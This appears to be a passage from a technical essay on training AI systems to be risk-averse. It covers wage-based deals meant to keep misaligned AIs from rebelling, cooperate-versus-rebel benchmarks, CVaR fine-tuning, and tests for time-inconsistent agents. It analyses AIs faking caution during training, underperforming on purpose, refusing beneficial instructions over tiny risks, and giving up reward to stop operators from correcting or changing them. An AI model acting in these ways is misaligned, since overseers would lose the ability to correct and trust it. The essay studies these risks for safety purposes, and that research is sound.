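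The most informative check compares the training score with a score that includes held-out failures, meaning recorded or simulated accidents that the agent never trained on. The team runs the policy in these situations and combines the results with ordinary episodes, weighting each group by its estimated probability. If the training score is 10 and the combined score is −14.7, the training episodes have missed the tail. The team can also check the learned η against fresh episodes. For CVaR, about a fraction τ of fresh returns should fall below η. For entropic risk, exp(−β(G − η)) should average about 1. If the robot learned η = 10 from batches without falls, the true average is about 3.4, but the team needs enough fresh episodes to include some falls before its estimate can show this.

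## Training language models towards constant risk aversion

The methods so far build tail aversion into the quantity that training maximises. Ordinary fine-tuning can instead teach a language model to choose cautiously between gambles, in the hope that it will also do so in situations that training didn't cover. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) as a precaution against misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

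One proposal is to train AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over their own wealth, so that an AI ranks gambles over money and computing power by their entropic certainty equivalents. Developers would pay these AIs a wage and, after some vetting, let them spend it as they like, so that a misaligned AI would have something to lose by rebelling.

### What cooperation costs

The paper's main example uses a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar (α in the paper, β here). Suppose a misaligned AI assigns a 50% chance to a rebellion succeeding and bringing it vast resources. If the rebellion fails, the AI gets nothing. Its developers promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, but it assigns only a 51% chance to them keeping the promise.

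With the utility 1 − exp(−0.01w), a successful rebellion has a utility of almost 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which reaches 0.5 when x is $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough to make the AI prefer cooperating. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want 98% of everything it could seize.

More generally, if the payment arrives with probability p and a rebellion succeeds with probability q, the offer must exceed

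(1/β) ln(p / (p − q))

An offer can work only if p is greater than q, so the scheme fails with an AI that is almost sure it would win. Forethought's answer is to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs and use their work to align later ones.

The AI in the example barely prefers to cooperate. Its certainty equivalent is $69.31 for a 50% chance of vast resources and $69.33 for a 51% chance of $394. Even a 51% chance of an unlimited payment would be worth only $71.33 to it. If it believed payment was 90% likely, the $394 offer would be worth $214, and an offer of $82 would be enough to make it cooperate. A developer would therefore gain far more from a record of keeping promises than from a bigger offer. Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, which mainly protects against an AI that is less risk-averse than intended.

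The $394 is a present value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

A larger β would make cooperation even cheaper, but it would also make petty theft more attractive. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At β = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.072 it steals. β can be lowered much further than it can be raised. At β = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, and its cooperation costs about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a very capable AI could easily earn for its owner.

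Thornley and MacAskill prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other kinds of risk aversion partly because an AI with CARA does not become more willing to take risks as its savings grow, and partly because trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. They also argue that the AI would keep CARA after reflecting on its own preferences.

The proposal counts future payments as part of present wealth, so discounting complicates it slightly. An AI that applies β = 0.01 to each year's dollars measures from a new starting date each year, as in Osogami's example of the two bills. At a 10% discount rate, today's plan implies a coefficient of only 0.0091 for next year's dollars, but the AI will apply 0.01 when next year arrives. It may therefore reverse some plans that involve delayed payments.

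### Usefulness, catastrophes and faked caution

Forethought argues that an AI that prefers $70 to a 50% chance of the universe need not be too timid to employ, because its risk aversion applies to its own resources and a suitable payment scheme can make it take risks with someone else's. Investment funds similarly use bonuses to get traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's.

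For example, suppose R measures how well a project went, from 0 to 1, and the AI receives −100 ln(1 − 0.9R) dollars. It gets nothing for a complete failure, about $60 for a half-success and about $230 for a complete success. At β = 0.01, it values an even chance of complete success or failure the same as a certain half-success, so it is risk-neutral about the project. The scheme needs a reliable measure of R, which may not exist for work such as alignment research. Forethought suggests paying for such work later, once people can judge it, or auditing samples of it.

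Payment could also discourage an AI from deliberately underperforming. If a task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the AI in the example would do the task for $1.99, while a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe.

The danger from catastrophes is harder to address. Very large losses dominate an entropic score, and an AI may care about much more than its own money. Suppose it cares only about human welfare and can turn money into welfare at a constant rate. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would add a tiny risk of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

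Thornley and MacAskill reply that wages help here too. A gain of $394 multiplies exp(−0.01w) by 0.019 at any level of wealth, so it removes about 98% of the disutility of a catastrophe, provided the AI can still spend the money on what it values. If the AI assigns probability r to being able to spend it this way, it will obey instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 50% and 10 when r is 90%.

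They accept that this does not fully solve the problem. If an instruction raised the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, r would have to be above 99.9%, and it is doubtful that wages would remain so reliably spendable in the worst catastrophes. Their advice not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare seems more important than this reply. They favour AIs whose main goal is to follow instructions within set limits, since the worst outcome for such an AI is a serious act of disobedience.

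A misaligned AI might also fake risk aversion. If it already has ambitious goals and understands that it is in training, it can give cautious answers until its developers deploy it. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their training may not work on such an AI, but they think it makes such an AI less likely to emerge. Many misaligned goals would be tolerable as long as the AI pursued them cautiously, so training could succeed without instilling exactly the right goals. Models also seem to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they understand their situation well enough to fake anything. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned from 32 examples to choose cautiously.

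That experiment shows how easily training produces cautious answers, but a model that was only faking caution would give the same answers. The argument about timing is therefore stronger for training that starts early than for training added to a finished model.

### From small gambles to astronomical ones

Developers can afford to offer models real gambles over small sums, but the choice that matters is whether a model attempts a takeover. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how far caution learned at low stakes carries over to high ones. Training uses prizes of up to $100, and the largest test prizes exceed the world economy by many orders of magnitude.

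Each test question offers a choice between "Cooperate", which has a higher probability of a modest gain, and "Rebel", which has a lower probability of a far larger gain. The main model, Qwen3-8B, chose to cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical cases before training.

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, raised the rate to about 70%.
- Tie training, which adds questions where two or more options are equally good, also reached about 70%.
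- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
- Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity as it runs, reached 39%.

Similar effects appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, one Gemma model and one Llama model. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates of 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

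This is a large change from such small stakes, but the best models still rebelled in nearly a third of the cases, and Zhang and colleagues say the training is not yet a reliable failsafe. The high-stakes questions also don't show that a model has learned β = 0.01. When outcomes differ by thousands of dollars or more, the entropic score depends almost entirely on the worst one. If two options have the same worst outcome, the one less likely to produce it scores higher, so a model can answer correctly just by picking the option with the smaller chance of losing.

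Questions where too much caution is a mistake are therefore essential. Some of the benchmark's questions include a "Steal" option, which suits an agent with β = 0.10 but not one with β = 0.01.

### Describing a character instead of answers

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, tried to teach the disposition without showing the models any benchmark questions. They wrote a constitution, a list of first-person statements about how the model regards risk and its own resources. One copy of the model had the constitution in its instructions and acted as teacher. Another copy answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the constitution, and training moved its word choices towards those to which the teacher assigned high probability.

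There were twelve constitutions, covering every combination of three choices:

- zero, two or four worked examples;
- statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") or procedures for particular situations;
- with or without a list of values along the utility curve.

All twelve constitutions gave the formula for CARA and a default β of 0.01. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B on each one.

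All four models followed a constitution well when it was in their instructions. After training without it, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on the standard questions, but the two Qwen models improved much less. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma models hardly changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. A team that stopped a Gemma run early could have wrongly concluded that the method did not work.

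The ranking changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer document or asking for a tool call instead of an answer. Across four such formats, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained on benchmark answers. On Gemma, training on answers did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because the researchers compared the best of its twelve runs with a single run of each rival method.

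Statements of identity worked better than procedures on all four models, while worked examples usually made the results worse.

Gemma-4-31B shows why it is dangerous to judge a model by cooperation alone. Its best character-trained version scored well on the standard high-stakes questions. In a separate test, the right choice was always a favourable gamble that an agent with β = 0.01 should accept and one with β = 0.10 should refuse. The model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question. It had learned to avoid risk without learning how much to avoid. An AI like this might also prefer a small, safe theft to a less certain wage.

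Under the constitutions, the model should follow a user's own attitude to risk when it handles the user's money, but the benchmark scores the CARA choice as correct even in questions about that money. Gemma's caution carried over only weakly to these questions, which may be the better result for a useful assistant.

Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate reward, the largest consistent side effect that Dhoot and colleagues found. This affects the proposal because people would have to evaluate some work before paying for it. A five-year delay raises the required payment from $394 to about $633 at a 10% discount rate, and to nearly $3,000 at a 50% rate. But a more impatient AI might also care less about the distant rewards of a takeover, so the net effect on safety is unclear. Changes in power-seeking were small, and general knowledge scores hardly changed.

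### Larger stakes are not greater wealth

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of models without such training. In one experiment, a model chose between a sure amount and an even gamble that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. By varying the sure amount, the researchers found each model's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the gap between this and the gamble's average.

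The table compares their results with calculated benchmarks for CARA at β = 0.01 and for logarithmic utility in an agent that already has $100,000. Under logarithmic utility, equal percentage changes in wealth count equally.

| Agent | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
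| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| CARA, β = 0.01 | 1.25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic utility, $100,000 in savings | under 0.01% | 13% |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. CARA also predicts more caution at higher stakes, but the measured increase is far too small for a single β to fit every stake. Claude Opus 5's risk premium implies a β of about 0.04 at $10 and 0.00000013 at $10 million, about 300,000 times lower. If its β had stayed at 0.04, the model would have valued the largest gamble at barely more than the gamble's worst outcome.

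Logarithmic utility also produces a premium that rises with the stakes, but an agent with that utility takes more risk as it gets richer, which CARA is supposed to prevent. Changing only the stakes therefore can't establish the property that Thornley and MacAskill want. A better test would keep the gamble fixed and change the stated bank balance. For a gamble averaging $10,000, the logarithmic premium falls from 12% with $1,000 in savings to about 0.1% with $1 million, while the CARA premium at β = 0.01 is 49% in both cases. Researchers could easily adapt the questions from Zhang and colleagues, which already include a bank balance.

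Alignment training may explain some of the caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues also suggest that models may be copying people, who tend to be more careful with larger sums.

Neither explanation fits every result. On a small gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was essentially risk-neutral. Most newer models in the study came closer to maximising the average payoff than their predecessors, and often treated a realistic scenario as only a set of numbers. Developers who want CARA will probably have to train for it, since gains in general ability seem to push many models towards risk neutrality.

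### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Another line of work uses CVaR to make harmful responses rarer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's judgements scores each response, and the language model learns to raise its average score without drifting too far from its original behaviour. An earlier method, Risk-Averse RLHF, replaces the average with CVaR, so training focuses on the worst fraction τ of responses to each prompt.

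The randomness here comes from the model's own choice of words, and the scores reflect what the developer values. CARA training instead concerns the AI's preferences about its own resources. A model that rarely produces toxic text could still accept any gamble with a high average payoff, so success with one kind of training is not evidence that the other will work.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that lets the user set τ at run time. During training, each prompt is paired with a randomly chosen τ. A small network predicts the score that cuts off the worst responses at that τ (η in the OCE formula). A second small network adjusts some of the model's parameters to suit τ. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

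They trained at levels from 10% to 90% and tested at levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives Pythia's CVaR on a task where higher scores mean less harmful responses. The untrained model's CVaR is between −2.83 and −2.38.

| Training method | τ = 20% | τ = 40% | τ = 60% | τ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
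| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Fixed model trained at 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed model trained at 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model and the fixed model trained at 10% both nearly match the separate models, and the differences are well within the variation between runs. On this task, a developer could therefore just train for the strictest level. Adjusting τ seems more useful for writing positive film reviews, where at τ = 80% the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the fixed one 0.79, although those results varied more.

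The objective averages CVaR over prompts, so it is risk-neutral about which prompts arrive. If one prompt in a thousand leads to dangerous responses, its tail gets only a thousandth of the weight in the objective. A CVaR level of 10% also averages the rarest failures with much more common outcomes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

*Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* applies recursive risk to preference training, mainly to limit the risk that comes from drifting away from the original model's behaviour. At each step the model produces one token, which is a word or word fragment. As in the earlier ten-step example, the level τ needs care. A response may run to hundreds of tokens, so a τ that suits whole responses could be extreme if a designer applied it at every token.

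### One choice at a time

The experiments on risk attitudes test single decisions, and even the tool-use questions from Dhoot and colleagues end after one tool call. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent, citing evidence that stated preferences correlate only weakly with such behaviour. Some answers also depend on how the question is presented. On a question about its own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

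A long task gives an AI many chances to rebel. If it has an independent 30% chance of rebelling in each situation it meets, the chance that it rebels at least once in ten situations is 97%. The chance could be much lower if failures are concentrated in a few kinds of situation, but single-choice tests can't measure how often those situations would come up.

Most of the test questions state the probabilities, but an agent with a real opportunity to rebel would also have to estimate them. An AI with perfect CARA at β = 0.01 will still rebel if it believes that rebellion has a 60% chance of success and that its chance of being paid is only 51%. Overconfidence would therefore defeat the scheme even if the training had worked as intended.

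The changing coefficients could also make a model reverse its planned choices. Suppose Claude Opus 5 evaluated a $10 million plan with the β it showed at that scale. One small step in the plan is a choice between a sure $9.80 and an even gamble on $5 or $15. With that β, the gamble is worth almost exactly $10, so the model would plan to take it. Faced with the same choice alone, it would value the gamble at about $9.50 and take the sure amount. This costs only 20 cents in expectation, but a similar change of coefficient could reverse a more important part of a plan.

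## Testing whether reversals make an agent unsafe to deploy

How much a reversal matters for safety depends on how the agent responds to it. *Me, myself and I* (2020), a paper on the mathematics of time-inconsistent control, distinguishes three kinds of agent. A naive agent revises its strategy without expecting to revise it again. A pre-committed agent keeps its first strategy even if it later prefers another. A sophisticated agent anticipates how its preferences will change and picks a strategy that it won't want to revise.

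A controller that recalculates at every step, like those of Singh and colleagues, is re-optimising if its objective can reverse. A policy fixed by training is committed, provided it keeps any running total it relies on. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) describes a committed agent as solving its problem once, at the start. A foreseeing agent is harder to build because it has to predict its own later choices. In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021), the committed agent finds the global optimum, while the foreseeing agent finds an equilibrium among its present and later selves.

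### The three behaviours after a fault

In the fault example, one job in ten has a fault and the rest return 100. A robot that maximizes CVaR at 10% plans to respond to a fault with a gamble that returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. Once a fault occurs, it prefers the safe repair, which returns 20.

| Behaviour | Choice after a fault | CVaR at 10%, from the start | Average return | Chance of −60 |
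|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-optimising | Safe repair | 20 | 92 | 0 |
| Committed | Gamble | 30 | 93 | 1% |
| Foreseeing | Safe repair | 20 | 92 | 0 |

The re-optimising and foreseeing robots get the same results only because neither can prepare for the fault. Suppose the robot can give up 3 points at the start for a service contract that raises the return of the safe repair from 20 to 28. The re-optimising robot expects to gamble, so it doesn't take the contract. It then repairs safely after all and scores 20. The foreseeing robot knows it will repair safely, so it takes the contract and scores 25. The committed robot skips the contract, gambles and scores 30.

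By the original objective, commitment is best in both versions. It is also the only behaviour that ever produces −60.

### Does re-optimising make an agent more dangerous?

Re-optimising can waste reward. Suppose the gamble needs a special tool kit, and buying it at the start reduces the reward by 5 points. The robot's plan to gamble scores 25 with the kit, against 20 for repairing safely without it, so it buys the kit. After a fault, it repairs safely and never uses the kit. It ends up with 95 or 15 points instead of 100 or 20. A seller who understands the robot can repeat the sale on every job, which philosophers call a money pump.

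The kit is a waste of money, but the robot that buys it never risks −60, so the reversal makes it more cautious than its plan. In the earlier coin-flip example, the reversal makes the agent less cautious. It planned to decline a gamble with a 1% chance of losing 90, then accepted it once the coin had landed. Re-optimising lowers its CVaR from 0 to −4.5 and creates a 0.5% chance of the loss. So a tester who knows only that an agent reverses its plans can't tell whether it is more or less dangerous than the plan.

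Singh and colleagues argue that inconsistent measures can lead an agent to accept a task as meeting a risk limit when no later outcome can meet it. This can't happen if the agent re-applies an OCE to the same total return. For any fixed η, the value of η + E[u(X − η)] at the start is the average of its values after the next step, and choosing η again in each later state can't lower those values. The score at the start is therefore never above the average of the later scores, so at least one later state scores as well or better. The opposite error is still possible. The earlier job with a rare disaster scored −24 at the start but −10 or −20 after the first step, so an agent with a limit of −22 would refuse the job even though it would find it acceptable after either outcome of that step.

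The same inequality complicates monitoring an agent by recomputing its CVaR during an episode, because the scores tend to rise even if the policy and the odds stay the same. The committed robot's plan scores 30 at the start, but its later scores (100 without a fault and −60 with one) average 84.

A more serious objection to re-optimising is that nobody chose the behaviour it produces. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, point out that an agent which re-applies such a risk measure separately in each state doesn't optimise the whole-return objective or, in general, any other objective a designer could write down. The designer therefore can't infer the tail of the agent's return distribution from the objective and has to measure it.

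### Is it safer to keep the plan?

The argument for commitment is that the agent will produce the return distribution that engineers approved. It is a good one if the model's probabilities are right. The table shows what happens to the repair robot when they are wrong.

| True chance of a fault | True chance that the gamble fails | CVaR at 10%, committed | CVaR at 10%, safe repair | Chance of −60, committed |
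|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 20 | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 4% |

If either probability is twice what the model assumes, the committed robot loses its whole advantage. If both are twice as high, it scores 20 points less than a robot that always repairs safely. The re-optimising robot scores 20 in every row, but this depends on the details of the example. In the coin-flip case, the committed agent is the one that declines the gamble, so errors in the gamble's odds can't hurt it.

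### Paying to bind a later self

The foreseeing robot knows that it will repair safely after a fault, which lowers its present objective by 10 points compared with gambling. It would therefore give up as many as 10 points at the start for a device that forced it to gamble. If the device takes 9 points, the robot accepts it and raises its CVaR from 20 to 21. Its average return falls from 92 to 84, and it now has a 1% chance of ending at −69.

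An agent can bind itself in many ways, such as switching off its planning software or discarding the parts for the safe repair. If an operator would order the safe repair after every fault, the robot loses the same 10 points as when it changes the plan itself, so its motive to bind itself could also become a motive to stop people from changing the plan. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

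The inference also applies to agents that never reverse. A committed CVaR robot would give up the same 10 points to prevent the operator's order, if it could. A risk-neutral robot would give up as much as 1 point, since gambling raises its average from 92 to 93, and an entropic robot with β = 0.01 would give up about 0.8. Any agent with a plan may have a reason to restrain its operator, though only an inconsistent agent has a reason to restrain itself. In this example, the reason to restrain the operator is at least ten times stronger under CVaR than under the other two objectives.

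Binding can also be harmless or even useful. In the coin-flip example, a foreseeing agent would give up as much as 4.5 points to remove the option of gambling, which eliminates the chance of losing 90. Safety depends on which options the agent removes and whether its operators can restore them.

An agent may acquire foresight after deployment. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives a procedure for training a re-optimising agent, which must decide when to stop a process, into a foreseeing one. Each round of training brings the agent's strategy at least one time step closer to the foreseeing strategy, and T − 1 rounds are always enough for a task of T periods. If an agent that keeps learning after deployment changes in a similar way, it could pass its tests as a re-optimiser and later develop a motive to bind itself.

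### What constant risk aversion protects against

Forethought thinks an AI would keep CARA on reflection because these preferences are consistent. An AI with CARA maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and resists the usual money pumps. If its probabilities are coherent, it also resists Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look acceptable individually but together guarantee a loss.

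CARA also avoids a problem with repeated bets that affects many other kinds of risk aversion. Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning 60 points or losing 50. One bet has a 10% CVaR of −50, so an agent that maximizes this measure refuses it. But a package of 1,000 independent bets wins 5,000 points on average and has a CVaR of about 1,950, so the agent would accept the package. It could then conclude that it should accept each bet. A thousand copies of the agent, each facing one bet, could reach the same conclusion if they cared about their combined total.

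An entropic agent with β = 0.01 values one bet at −9.4 points. Its scores for independent gambles add up, so it values a package of 1,000 such bets at about −9,400 and has no reason to reverse either judgment. Its preferences are consistent, but that doesn't make it sensible to refuse a package that loses money only about 0.2% of the time.

Forethought concedes that real AIs can only approximate CARA and that the errors may leave them open to exploitation. But it argues that an AI can't fix computational limits by revising its preferences, so the errors give it no motive to abandon CARA. That seems right about the AI's motives, but others could still exploit the errors. CARA's protection also depends on a constant β, so it doesn't extend to a model like Claude Opus 5, whose implied coefficient fell sharply as the stakes rose.

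Consistency also doesn't make an agent accept changes to its goals. Forethought itself observes that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and avoid modification. Suppose engineers want to raise the repair robot's β from 0.01 to 0.02, which would make it repair safely. Judged by its present objective, this change leaves the robot about 0.8 points worse off, just as the operator's order did. A robot that is immune to money pumps would still give up as much as 0.8 points to keep its old coefficient.

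### What the hedging experiments measured

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* directly compares committed and time-consistent agents in finance. An agent sells a one-year option, worth about $12, on a basket of four American bank stocks. It trades the stocks every day to offset its possible losses and pays 0.1% on each trade. The simulated prices come from a model fitted to ten years of market data.

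The time-consistent agent applies CVaR at every step and comes in six versions, which differ in the loss function used to train their risk estimates. The table shows the average loss, in dollars, in the worst 5% of 10,000 test runs for agents trained at the 5% level. All the agents trained on a one-year option, but most of the tests started with less time left on the option.

| Time to expiry at the start | Committed | Time-consistent, range over six versions |
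|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 8 months | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 months | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

Over the full year, the committed agent makes an average profit of $0.22, while the time-consistent agents lose about $1.10. At horizons of six months or less, every time-consistent version has smaller tail losses. The paper's explanation is that the committed agent holds more stock and uses the gains that stocks earn on average as a buffer against a bad ending. With two months left, it has little time to build that buffer.

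The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committed agent, because its inputs don't include its profit so far. The paper omits this input because adding a known sum shifts CVaR by the same amount. That reasoning holds for the time-consistent agents, but an agent that minimises the CVaR of the total needs the input, since profit so far is its buffer against later losses. Training also used a fixed random seed, so the figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. Neither kind of agent re-optimises, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the cost of a reversal.

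Training errors sometimes mattered more than the choice of objective. Among agents trained at the 1% level, the committed agent lost an average of $9.42 in its worst 1% of runs. Four of the six time-consistent versions lost less, the best averaging $8.77, even though only the committed agent was trained to minimise this figure. The paper suggests that too few extreme losses appeared in training.

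The agents' own risk estimates were also unreliable. One time-consistent agent, trained at the 5% level, estimated its recursive risk at 137, while a slower method based on nested simulation gave 150. Another version estimated 108, while the slower method gave 154. Anyone relying on that version's estimate to approve it would have understated its recursive risk by 30%.

Cherrat and colleagues studied a simpler option that expires after 30 days, for which they could compute nearly exact solutions. Applying CVaR recursively, at every step, gave a result 8.4% worse than applying it to the total. They also show why recursive CVaR depends on how often the agent trades. Suppose the total hedging error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 and splits into equal, independent parts, one for each trading date. CVaR of the total at 5% is about −$2.06 for any number of dates. Recursive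 CVaR is −$6.50 with ten dates and −$11.30 with thirty, because its magnitude grows with the square root of the number of dates.

### An approval procedure

Testers should first find out what the agent maximises, including the risk measure, its coefficient or level, the reward scale, the discount factor, and whether the measure applies to the whole return or at every step. They also need to know whether any software replans while the agent runs. The training and deployment code is the best source, since a written description may omit things such as automatic reward scaling. These details indicate what to expect from the other tests. For example, an exact entropic agent with a fixed β and no discounting should never reverse, so a reversal would point to a bug or a training error.

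In the next test, testers save the agent's complete state, including its memory, at many points in many episodes, especially after something has gone wrong. They let one copy continue from each point and start another copy there as if the episode had just begun. If the copies choose differently, the agent's behaviour depends on its history or its clock, and restarting it could change its plan. Testers should then run whole episodes under both behaviours and compare the tails. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* proposes a training procedure as a measure of inconsistency, and testers can adapt it for an agent that replans. The more rounds the agent needs before its plans match its behaviour, the less testers can learn from its stated plans about what it will do.

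If the agent keeps a running total, testers should reset the total, delay it by a step, and feed it values in the wrong units. Suppose a normal job returns only 25, so the repair robot starts with a target of 25 and repairs safely. If an error raises the remaining target to 35, the robot gambles, because the target is now above the threshold of about 28.9. The robot's CVaR drops from 20 to 16.5, and it has a 1% chance of −60, which the approved plan ruled out.

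A running total can change an agent's behaviour even without a risk measure. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximise expected reward but have to stop when their budget runs out. In their example, the budget is a user's remaining satisfaction with an AI assistant. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the better average, 7 points against 4.5.

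With a budget of 10 and one answer left, however, the assistant can't lose more than 10 points. Its average becomes 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed answer and risks a loss of 100, most of which falls on the user. By the same calculation, it does this at any budget below 50. A tester who always started it with a budget of 100 and one answer left would never see this behaviour. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that the agent ignores the limit if its budget is large enough, and that the budget required shrinks as the end approaches. Testers therefore have to vary the budget and the remaining time together.

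The replanning interval needs the same treatment. The repair robot gambles after a fault if it replans only between jobs, but repairs safely if it also replans during a job. An engineer who made it replan less often to save computing time could raise the chance of a −60 outcome from 0 to 1% without changing the objective. Because discounting can make risk aversion fade, some tests must also run as long as the longest planned deployment.

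Finally, testers should measure the tail in environments that differ from the training model. They can double the probability of each known hazard, first separately and then together, and add kinds of failure that the agent has never encountered. They should report the number of serious failures as well as CVaR, because CVaR can improve while serious failures become more common, as happens when the repair robot commits to gambling.

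### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 30,000 independent test episodes without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^30,000. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/30,000 ≈ 3.0/30,000 ≈ 1/10,000

If the true rate were higher than 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean test would have been less than 5%. The test therefore bounds the rate at about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of episodes, so a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean episodes.

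A failure rate just below the bound may still be too high. Despite the clean test, a fleet that runs a million episodes a year could have about 100 failures a year. A single failure in the 30,000 episodes would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. If the team then changes the agent, it has to start counting again, because the earlier episodes were run with a different agent.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, which is easy to overstate. If the 30,000 episodes come from 100 runs in each of 300 simulated buildings, and a building's layout largely determines whether the robot fails, then the evidence is closer to that from 300 independent episodes, and the bound is closer to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in deployment as in the test. An agent that fakes caution while its developers are watching would break this assumption, and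 running more episodes of the same kind wouldn't help.

Testers can reduce the number of episodes by starting in the dangerous states. If 3,000 episodes that begin with a fault produce no serious failure, the failure rate after a fault is below about 1 in 1,000. Since faults occur in 10% of jobs, failures that follow a fault affect fewer than about 1 job in 10,000. This takes a tenth as many episodes as testing from ordinary starting states, but it relies on the 10% figure and does not measure failures that occur without a fault.

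### Results that should block deployment

The owner should set limits on the tail and on the rate of serious failures before testing begins. Any of these results should then stop the deployment:

- The agent breaches a limit when it runs with its actual replanning schedule, even if its original plan stays within the limit.
- A plausible change in the environment's probabilities causes a breach.
- A lost or corrupted running total makes the agent take a risk that the approved plan excluded, and no fallback catches the error.
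- The agent gives up reward to prevent its operators from stopping it or changing its objective.
- The deployment would last longer than the tests did, or use a different replanning interval.

The last of these is often easy to fix by running more tests or restricting deployment to the conditions already tested. An agent that gives up reward to keep its operators out is much more serious. Removing the action it used may not be enough, because the incentive remains and the agent may find another way to act on it.

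A reversal towards caution doesn't have to block deployment, as long as the team approves the resulting behaviour. The re-optimising repair robot could pass, although its owner should stop it from buying tool kits it will never use. The committed robot would fail if −60 stands for an injury and the owner accepts at most one injury in 10,000 jobs, because it causes one in 100, even though it has the higher CVaR and never departs from its plan.
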